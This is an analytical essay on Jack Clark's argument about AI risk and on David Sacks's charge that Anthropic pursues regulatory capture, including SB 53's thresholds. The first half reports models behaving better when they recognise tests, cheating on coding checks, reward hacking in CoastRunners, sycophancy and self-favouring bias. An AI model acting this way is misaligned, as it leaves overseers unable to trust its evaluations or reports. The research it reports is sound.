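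Sonnet 4.5 was readier than its predecessors to voice the suspicion that it was being tested, but it did no better than they did when the UK institute asked the models outright to sort tests from real use. Anthropic did not have a complete explanation, but suspected that it had trained the model on more scenarios resembling the tests. This counts against Clark's claim that awareness comes with size, as does the fact that Opus 4.1, usually taken to be larger than Sonnet 4, voiced the suspicion less often.

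The transcripts are also less uncanny than Clark's description. In one, a simulated user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion and then switched to the opposite one. Sonnet 4.5 objected that people do not change their minds like this, and said it thought the user was testing it. In another, Sonnet 4.5 rightly found a setup suspicious, but partly because it had permission to edit configuration files, which is common in real use. Anthropic noted that a human reader would also have suspected a test in most of these cases.

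After the talk, someone asked whether Clark had mistaken trained behaviour for a mind. He replied in a preamble to the published text that his argument holds whether the model is really self-aware or only acting like a person, because either way something complicated is happening inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict. This is a good reply, and Anthropic's incomplete explanation supports it. But it also means that his argument doesn't need the creature. Clark had told his audience to choose between a mysterious creature and a simple, predictable machine, and his preamble describes a third possibility, a complicated and unpredictable machine.

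He also did not mention the most practical reason to worry about test awareness, which is that it makes safety tests harder to trust. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than half as much as Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's main measure. In about 52,000 runs of scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, frame or sabotage someone, it acted deceptively twice. But it behaved unusually well whenever it recognised a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said he now adds a mental asterisk to every such score, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

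Anthropic tried to find out how much of the improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested. Its researchers located patterns inside the model that corresponded to this recognition and suppressed them. Even then, the worst rates of misbehaviour they saw were lower than for earlier models. Filtering out unrealistic messages cut test awareness by about a quarter and raised misbehaviour by only about 5%. Some of the improvement was therefore real, though neither experiment removed the awareness entirely.

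Evidence for the premise has grown since. Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and its internal patterns appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models misbehaved less and said more often that they were being tested. Those two trends are hard to separate, for the reason Hobbhahn gave.

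### The boat and the friend

Clark supported the claim that AI systems' goals can differ from what people want with an example from his time at OpenAI with Amodei. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), they described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

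The mistake was in the reward, as DeepMind (2020) explained. Rewards along the way are safe if they depend only on a measure of progress $\Phi$, so that moving from position $s$ to position $s'$ earns

$$r(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Going backwards then loses as much reward as going forwards gains, and a full circle adds up to zero (ignoring any discount for delay). In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for hitting three more targets on every circle.

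Clark said there was no difference between the boat and a language model rewarded for something like being helpful. There are at least two differences. One is that developers have since applied the fixes that he and Amodei proposed, which were to let programs imitate people, who would mostly finish the race, and to have people judge the results. Clark and Amodei thought that even a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Today's chatbots learn from human writing and from human ratings.

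The ratings are also flawed. Nobody can write down a $\Phi$ for helpfulness, so developers reward what people approve of, and people approve of flattery. In the same issue, Clark summarised a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models told that person they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. A model trained to win such ratings has the same problem as the boat, because it is rewarded for approval rather than helpfulness.

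The other difference is that people can give a language model instructions. Anthropic tests whether its models cheat on coding tasks, for instance by writing code that passes the visible checks without solving the problem. Some of the tasks can't be solved honestly, and in those cases the model should say so.

| Model, in order of release | Tasks that earlier models cheated on | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat |
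|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 70% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |

Anthropic designed these tests to provoke cheating, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Sonnet 3.7 was a lot like the boat, since telling it not to cheat made no difference. Seven months later, Sonnet 4.5 cheated less often and mostly stopped when told to. Clark's comparison fits the way these systems go wrong, but he was wrong to say that nothing had changed.

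Clark's other example was a friend who has manic episodes and announces that he will move to Antarctica, or sell everything and drive out of state. Clark tells him that it is a bad idea and that he should sleep on it. He said a modern AI system would tell the friend he was absolutely right.

This was less true of Sonnet 4.5 than of earlier models. In Anthropic's test cases about people with severe mental illness or delusions, it gave in much less often. But it sometimes overcorrected. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans lacked vitamin D, the model put the figure at 25 to 40%, but when the user claimed 70%, it said 5 to 25%. Contradicting someone in a manic episode by reflex is no more helpful than giving in to them, so the overcorrection supports Clark's broader point that getting the right response is hard. The evidence does not support his remark that systems develop more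 complicated goals as they get smarter. He offered it as his own experience, and the 2025 tests pointed to better behaviour from smarter models, subject to Hobbhahn's caveat.

### AI that helps to build its successors

Clark's last premise was that coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were speeding up developers and writing substantial parts of the systems used to train future models. A couple of years earlier, AI had helped programmers only slightly, and a couple of years before that, it had been useless for AI development. He said this was not yet self-improving AI. The 2026 measurements, including METR's assessment of Anthropic, have confirmed the direction of the trend he described.

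He then went further, saying that because the system that helps design its successor is also increasingly self-aware, it will "surely eventually" think for itself about how it would like to be designed. A moment later he said only that he could not rule this out. The evidence supports this second, much weaker claim. Clark was also bringing self-awareness back into the argument, after declaring it irrelevant in his preamble.

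A consistent bias is enough for a model to pass something unwanted on to its successor, and biases are easy to find. Anthropic asked four Claude models to pick the best of several poems, each credited to a different AI model. All four tended to favour the poem credited to themselves, though Sonnet 4.5 did so least. That preference is harmless, but a similar one in a model that chooses training data would be hard to spot and could carry over from one generation to the next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepted that AI capable of fully building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

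### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is wrong to picture AI as a creature. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticised both utopians and doomsayers for treating AI as something like a separate species. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they think it is minor.

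Their main argument is that a new method changes little until someone turns it into a product, people adopt it and organisations rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners redesigned the whole floor around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and with reason. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

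Mowshowitz complained that speakers at The Curve who treated AI as normal nearly always tacitly assumed that its abilities would soon stop improving. This complaint is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI's effects would be slow even if research sped up without limit. Clark partly agrees with them, since he had given Tyler Cowen much the same reasons for expecting modest economic growth.

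Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so the pace of research matters little. But Clark's worry about successors concerns what happens inside AI companies, where little slows adoption because the product is software, the staff are keen, and nobody has to rebuild a factory. Clark went on parental leave in November 2025, and when he returned in late February he found that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing Claude's work instead. Anthropic is a very unusual employer, but its example is relevant here because Clark's argument is about AI companies.

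In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He added that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. If recursive self-improvement did cause a sudden jump, his framework would, by his own account, no longer apply. He and Clark now disagree mainly about whether it will, and slow adoption in hospitals and factories is little evidence either way.

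### Listening and transparency

Clark's remedy was surprisingly mild. He thought that people in AI spent too much time arguing about particular dangers and too little listening to the public. One of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, had told him of a nightmare in which she was stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming but unable to make it move. He wanted laboratories to hear from labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also wanted people to force companies like his to publish what they know: economic data for those worried about jobs, platform monitoring data for those worried about mental health and children, and details of misalignment for those worried about AI systems being misaligned. He expected a crisis that would make it politically easier for policymakers to take more ambitious measures, and he wanted transparency rules in place before then.

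His own evidence shows why such rules would be useful. The public knows about Sonnet 4.5's test awareness because Anthropic chose to report it. Anthropic also compared the model with other developers' models, but could not say how much test awareness distorted the comparison, because it generally had no access to those models' written reasoning. A rule that applied to every developer could fill that gap. It could also win support from people who do not share Clark's fear. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal, and Sabrina Ross of Meta wrote after the conference that those who fear AI want transparency to catch early signs of danger, while enthusiasts want it to build trust.

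However, if models can tell when they are being tested, published test results are the least trustworthy data. Records of how models behave in real use would be more useful. Clark asked for such records on mental health, but only for "details" on misalignment.

The harder objection is that transparency is too little if danger is near. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, has made this complaint about Amodei, and it applies to Clark with some force because of his own verdict on "no regret" measures in issue 405. Publishing data is one such measure, and by October he had not given up the forecast date. The best defence is that he saw transparency as preparation for stronger rules, but that defence holds only if the first crisis is mild and slow enough for governments to pass those rules afterwards.

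Amodei partly answered the complaint in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he called for binding rules. Such rules are more in proportion to the danger he describes. He published it eight months after Clark's talk, when the earlier of Anthropic's forecast dates was only months away.

### The Cosmos lecture

Clark restated his case at Oxford on 20 May 2026, in a lecture organised with the Cosmos Institute and published in *Import AI 458* (2026). By then he was Anthropic's head of public benefit and led its new Anthropic Institute, according to a listener's account, *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026). He repeated his claim that AI is more grown than made, and argued that nobody could treat it as a normal technology if it advanced as far as he expected. He replaced the image of the child turning on the light with a choice between exploring the future and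 retreating from the present.

He was blunter about the danger, saying that one could construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone on the planet. In October he had seen a path to AI that designs its own successor, and he now thought this could happen within two years.

Clark's Oxford talk left out the boat, the friend and the test-awareness figures, and much of its evidence was personal. He said that AI systems had advised him on his marriage and, in August 2025, had persuaded him to go back to therapy. In October, two months after he got that advice, he had told The Curve that an AI system would cheer on a man in a manic episode. Both accounts can be true, because these systems' responses depend heavily on the person and the model, but he told the Oxford audience only about the good advice.

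Clark proposed less policy in the lecture than in his talk at The Curve. He raised the question of how society should divide up scarce computing power, and in the discussion afterwards he urged the British government to employ ten or twenty people to forecast what AI might do. He did not repeat his call for people to force data out of the laboratories. He made a new point, that slowing AI down would probably be good if there were an elegant way to do it. He thought commercial and geopolitical rivalry was drawing attention away from the risk to the species, and he accepted that everyone was stuck without a coordinated global slowdown.

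The listener was not convinced that it had to be. According to the account, carbon emissions come from everywhere, while the computing power for AI sits in a small number of chip factories and data centres, where governments could measure it and cap the amount used to train any one model. Clark's reading of R1 suggests that developers could get around such a cap through distillation. But distillation requires an existing model to copy, so a cap that held at the frontier would also slow the developers copying frontier models.

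## David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and the replies

On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published his essay, David Sacks attacked it on X. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

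Regulatory capture occurs when a firm shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often against competitors. It often works through fixed costs. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate at the time, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. The rule can therefore benefit the large company, which also has to comply, by putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

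### The week after the post

Clark called the attack "perplexing" in remarks to Bloomberg, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. On X he offered to work with Sacks on a federal standard, and said that simple rules with a threshold to protect startups would help the whole industry. He compared the rules to food and medicine labels. He feared that without such rules, a crisis would bring the sort of reactive regulation he thought had hurt nuclear power.

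Sacks then denied a Bloomberg report that his criticism had contributed to federal scrutiny of Anthropic. He said that the White House had just approved Claude for government use, and that it was Anthropic that had chosen to present itself as a "foe" of the administration, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote a longer and more useful criticism of AI safety organisations in general. He thought they did good technical work but hired people who thought alike. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why funders such as the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for most forecasts of AI progress. He wrote that someone could have studied Google's search algorithm in 1997 and declared it a threat to mankind. Mowshowitz replied that almost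 nobody had raised such an alarm about search, while people had worried about AI long before it worked. He added that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan, a leading sceptic, $863,143 to develop a benchmark. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disagreed with much of Krishnan's post but conceded that forecasters had drawn on too narrow a range of expertise.

The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, has invested in it. Sacks replied by accusing Hoffman of funding "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump, and neither man said much about regulation.

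Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and wrote that the company had opposed only one provision of the president's budget bill, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

### The case on each side

Sacks had given his reasons more fully on the *All-In* podcast on 3 October. According to Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, a machine transcript, he said that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand in total, and had passed 118 laws. He said startups would have to work out what to report in each state, to whom and by when. He credited America's lead on the internet to its single national market, since a European startup that succeeded in its home country still had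 to learn the rules of some 30 others. He argued that 50 sets of AI rules would lose America that advantage in a race with China.

Anthropic's conduct fits Sacks's suspicion in some ways. It lobbied against the moratorium, and it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, California's transparency law. The law also required little new of Anthropic, which wrote in its endorsement that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. A company seeking regulatory capture would favour a rule that requires almost no change from it but may burden a less careful rival.

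Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred one federal standard, had proposed one months earlier, and supported SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. He wrote that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

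The argument about customers is only a partial answer to the charge. A startup that builds a product on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own model is a competitor, and one that runs someone else's open-weight model is a lost sale. On the same podcast, one of Sacks's co-hosts described moving his company's work to a Chinese open-weight model because it was much cheaper.

### Belief and self-interest

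People who knew Clark mostly dismissed the idea that his essay was a calculated attempt to scare people. An employee of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who posts as Roon, thought Anthropic was obviously sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish something that sounded so strange to ordinary people unless they believed it.

That is good evidence about Clark's beliefs but weak evidence about Anthropic's interests. People can sincerely believe what is good for their company, and a company founded by people who fear AI will tend to want rules it already follows. But a commercial interest in regulation doesn't make the danger imaginary. Sacks has an interest too, because his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in AI startups, which benefit from light regulation.

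By March 2026 Sacks had conceded that Anthropic might have ideological motives, but he said that its policies were "a form of regulatory capture" regardless, because they would protect big companies from new entrants. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, reported the remarks and itself objected that Anthropic had hired officials from the Biden administration, supported state regulation and given $20 million to a political action committee that backs AI restrictions. Amodei had already responded to the point about hiring, saying that Anthropic employed people from both parties and had former Trump officials on its advisory council. The donation is better evidence than the hiring that Anthropic was making a serious effort to shape the law, but it does not show why.

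If intent no longer matters, the charge of regulatory capture rests entirely on effects, and large firms can comply with almost any safety rule more easily than small ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, used restaurants as an example. Big chains cope with regulation more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with food safety rules.

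Anthropic's defenders also argue that its stance harmed the company. Mowshowitz found it laughable that a company would pursue capture by antagonising the White House official in charge of AI. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was in Washington on 4 December 2025, trying to repair relations with the administration and meeting senators from both parties. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, although that may have had nothing to do with the lobbying. But Anthropic kept growing despite the quarrel, and its annual revenue rate rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion the following August. The harm was small relative to the business, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was acting against its interests.

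Internal records of why Anthropic backed or opposed particular bills would settle the question of motive. The best public evidence would be its position on a rule that burdened it more than its largest rivals. SB 53 doesn't provide that evidence because it puts the same duties on Google and Meta.

### Who pays under SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

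| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None, whatever its revenue |
| Model above 10²⁶, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report with each new model, covering such things as its release date, languages and intended uses; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Model above 10²⁶, revenue above $500 million | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments, and outside evaluators' part in them, with each new model; regularly send the state a summary of risks from models used inside the company |

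Amodei's word "exempt" was therefore not quite right, because a company below the revenue line still owes the duties in the middle row if it passes the computing test. Few startups could pass it. *SB 53 FAQs*, which dealt with an earlier draft, put the cost of a training run of that size in the high tens of millions of dollars. A company that can pay for such a run can also afford duties such as listing the languages its model supports.

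DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, gives a sense of how high the line is. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training it took

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A startup could train a model on that scale without owing California anything. Nor does fine-tuning someone else's giant model seem to bring a startup within the law, since the definition of a frontier developer turns on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

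Nobody has a firm list of the companies covered. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also put the threshold far above any existing model, which would mean the law covered no one. *SB 53 FAQs* named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed the threshold. On either account, the requirements fall on very large companies, most of them richer than Anthropic was in 2025. The threshold does favour efficiency, though, because a developer that reached the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations for that model.

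This also weakens the argument about fifty states. If every state passed SB 53, a startup below the threshold would still have no obligations under it. Other kinds of laws do burden small firms, such as Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, which Sacks attacked on the podcast. He said a lender using AI to assess mortgages could break that law without considering race if its decisions had a disparate impact on a protected group, and that the model's developer could be liable too. His complaint about startups is much stronger against Colorado's law than against SB 53, which Anthropic backed.

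He also called SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent", and the law's findings give that view some support. In them, the California legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. If California lowers the thresholds, Sacks's prediction will be much more credible. Figures on compliance spending and the number of new frontier developers would test the rest of his claim.

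### Who started the state bills

The second half of Sacks's post has the least support. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in February 2024, and Anthropic's main contribution was to weaken it. That summer, Anthropic wrote to legislators offering its support if they amended the bill. It asked them to remove most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm, drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and delete a requirement for cloud providers to check the identity of large customers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

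Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. This was short of an endorsement, but more favourable than the response of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ThePrint reported had all raised objections. Newsom vetoed the bill and appointed a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

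The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic only as a supporter. In its July analysis, the same committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

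Krishnan's version of the charge, that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, is closer to the record, since such groups did sponsor and support the bill. But "sneak" is a poor description, because the bill followed a public veto and a published report, and the state Senate had passed it 37–0. And no single company could plausibly be the main cause of a thousand bills in 50 states, many of which had little to do with catastrophic risk.

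Gizmodo came to a similar view from the left. Its article *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* called regulatory capture a real concern, found little evidence that Anthropic had caused the state laws, and accused Sacks of benefiting from capture himself. It wrongly said that Anthropic had opposed SB 1047. It reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's amount, and that OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025.

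Gizmodo's example of successful capture was a set of state privacy laws that technology companies had lobbied for and approved of, which gave them mild rules for themselves. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 fits this pattern better than it fits Sacks's story. Anthropic asked for fewer penalties and no new regulator, then endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, which was weaker still. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". Drafts, lobbying disclosures and correspondence with legislators would show how much Anthropic's requests strengthened or weakened each bill.

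Mowshowitz reported that, a week before his post, Sacks had praised SB 53 as a good candidate for a national framework. Mowshowitz seems to have had the podcast in mind, but "praised" is too strong for what Sacks said there. Sacks called the state bills very concerning and said that if SB 53 were the whole story, it would be "a bunch of red tape" and "wouldn't be so bad". MeriTalk summarised him as saying the bill wasn't bad by itself. The remark is still awkward for Sacks because he made it eleven days before blaming Anthropic for the frenzy, and SB 53 was the one state law Anthropic had clearly endorsed.

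### The federal standard that both sides want

Amodei and Sacks both say they want one national standard, but they disagree about what should happen until there is one. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws for ten years with no federal rules in their place, and the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Amodei took the vote as a bipartisan rejection of that approach. Sacks attributed it to Republicans, who he said were so angry at big technology companies over censorship that they wouldn't support anything that seemed to help the industry.

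The administration tried again in December 2025, when Trump issued an executive order telling Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios to draft a proposal for Congress. The proposal, published in March 2026, was a few pages long. A speaker on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as very broad preemption (federal law would override state laws) with "very little in the way of federal policy". Mowshowitz was more favorable in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*. He welcomed some of the proposals and the administration's acceptance that preemption had to come through Congress with some policy attached.

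That month, Sacks said Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). In August, Kahn wrote that a San Francisco sandwich shop still faced more federal regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic.

One possible compromise, available throughout the dispute, is a federal law that copies SB 53 and overrides state versions. It would remove the patchwork of state laws and keep the transparency requirements. Wiener proposed SB 53 as the national standard in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress voted on such a bill, Anthropic would have to show that it really prefers federal rules, and Sacks would have to show that he objected to fifty separate regimes and not to regulation itself.

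### Sacks's argument in 2026

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. By then the dispute had moved from transparency to government approval. He accused Anthropic of wanting companies to get Washington's approval before they released models or sold chips abroad. An approval process, unlike a published safety report, can delay a rival's product. The charge became stronger in June, when Amodei called for binding rules.

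In August, Sacks repeated the charge of capture, arguing that Anthropic's strategy would eliminate competition from startups and open-weight models, as Kahn reported. After the investor Gavin Baker also criticised Anthropic on the *All-In* podcast, Amodei wrote on X that the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models. Sacks responded that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers), and that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead. Sacks summarised the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while he thought it was too powerful to centralise.

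SB 53 fits what Amodei said about open-weight models, since it lets developers release weights. An approval regime could conflict with it if the rules required developers to monitor or recall every copy of a model, which would in effect ban open weights without mentioning them. The wording of any bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence on this than either man's account of the company's intentions.

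In September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for ways to slow frontier development, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he rejected both a waiver from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also questioned METR's independence. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

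He was right that a company can decline to build a model it believes is too dangerous, but if it stops alone, a rival may take the lead. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust case, which is presumably why they wanted the waiver. The antitrust authorities could show whether a waiver was necessary by stating clearly which safety agreements are lawful.

Liability also has the advantage of punishing harm without requiring a regulator to predict it. However, it works only after the harm, and only if victims can prove the cause and the company can pay. It is an odd choice for someone worried about startups, because a lawsuit is also a fixed cost, and product liability has no general exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue. The European Union will start applying strict product liability to standalone software on 9 December 2026. Comparing what insurers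 charge small developers for that risk with what SB 53 costs large ones will provide some of the first real evidence on which approach protects incumbents more.
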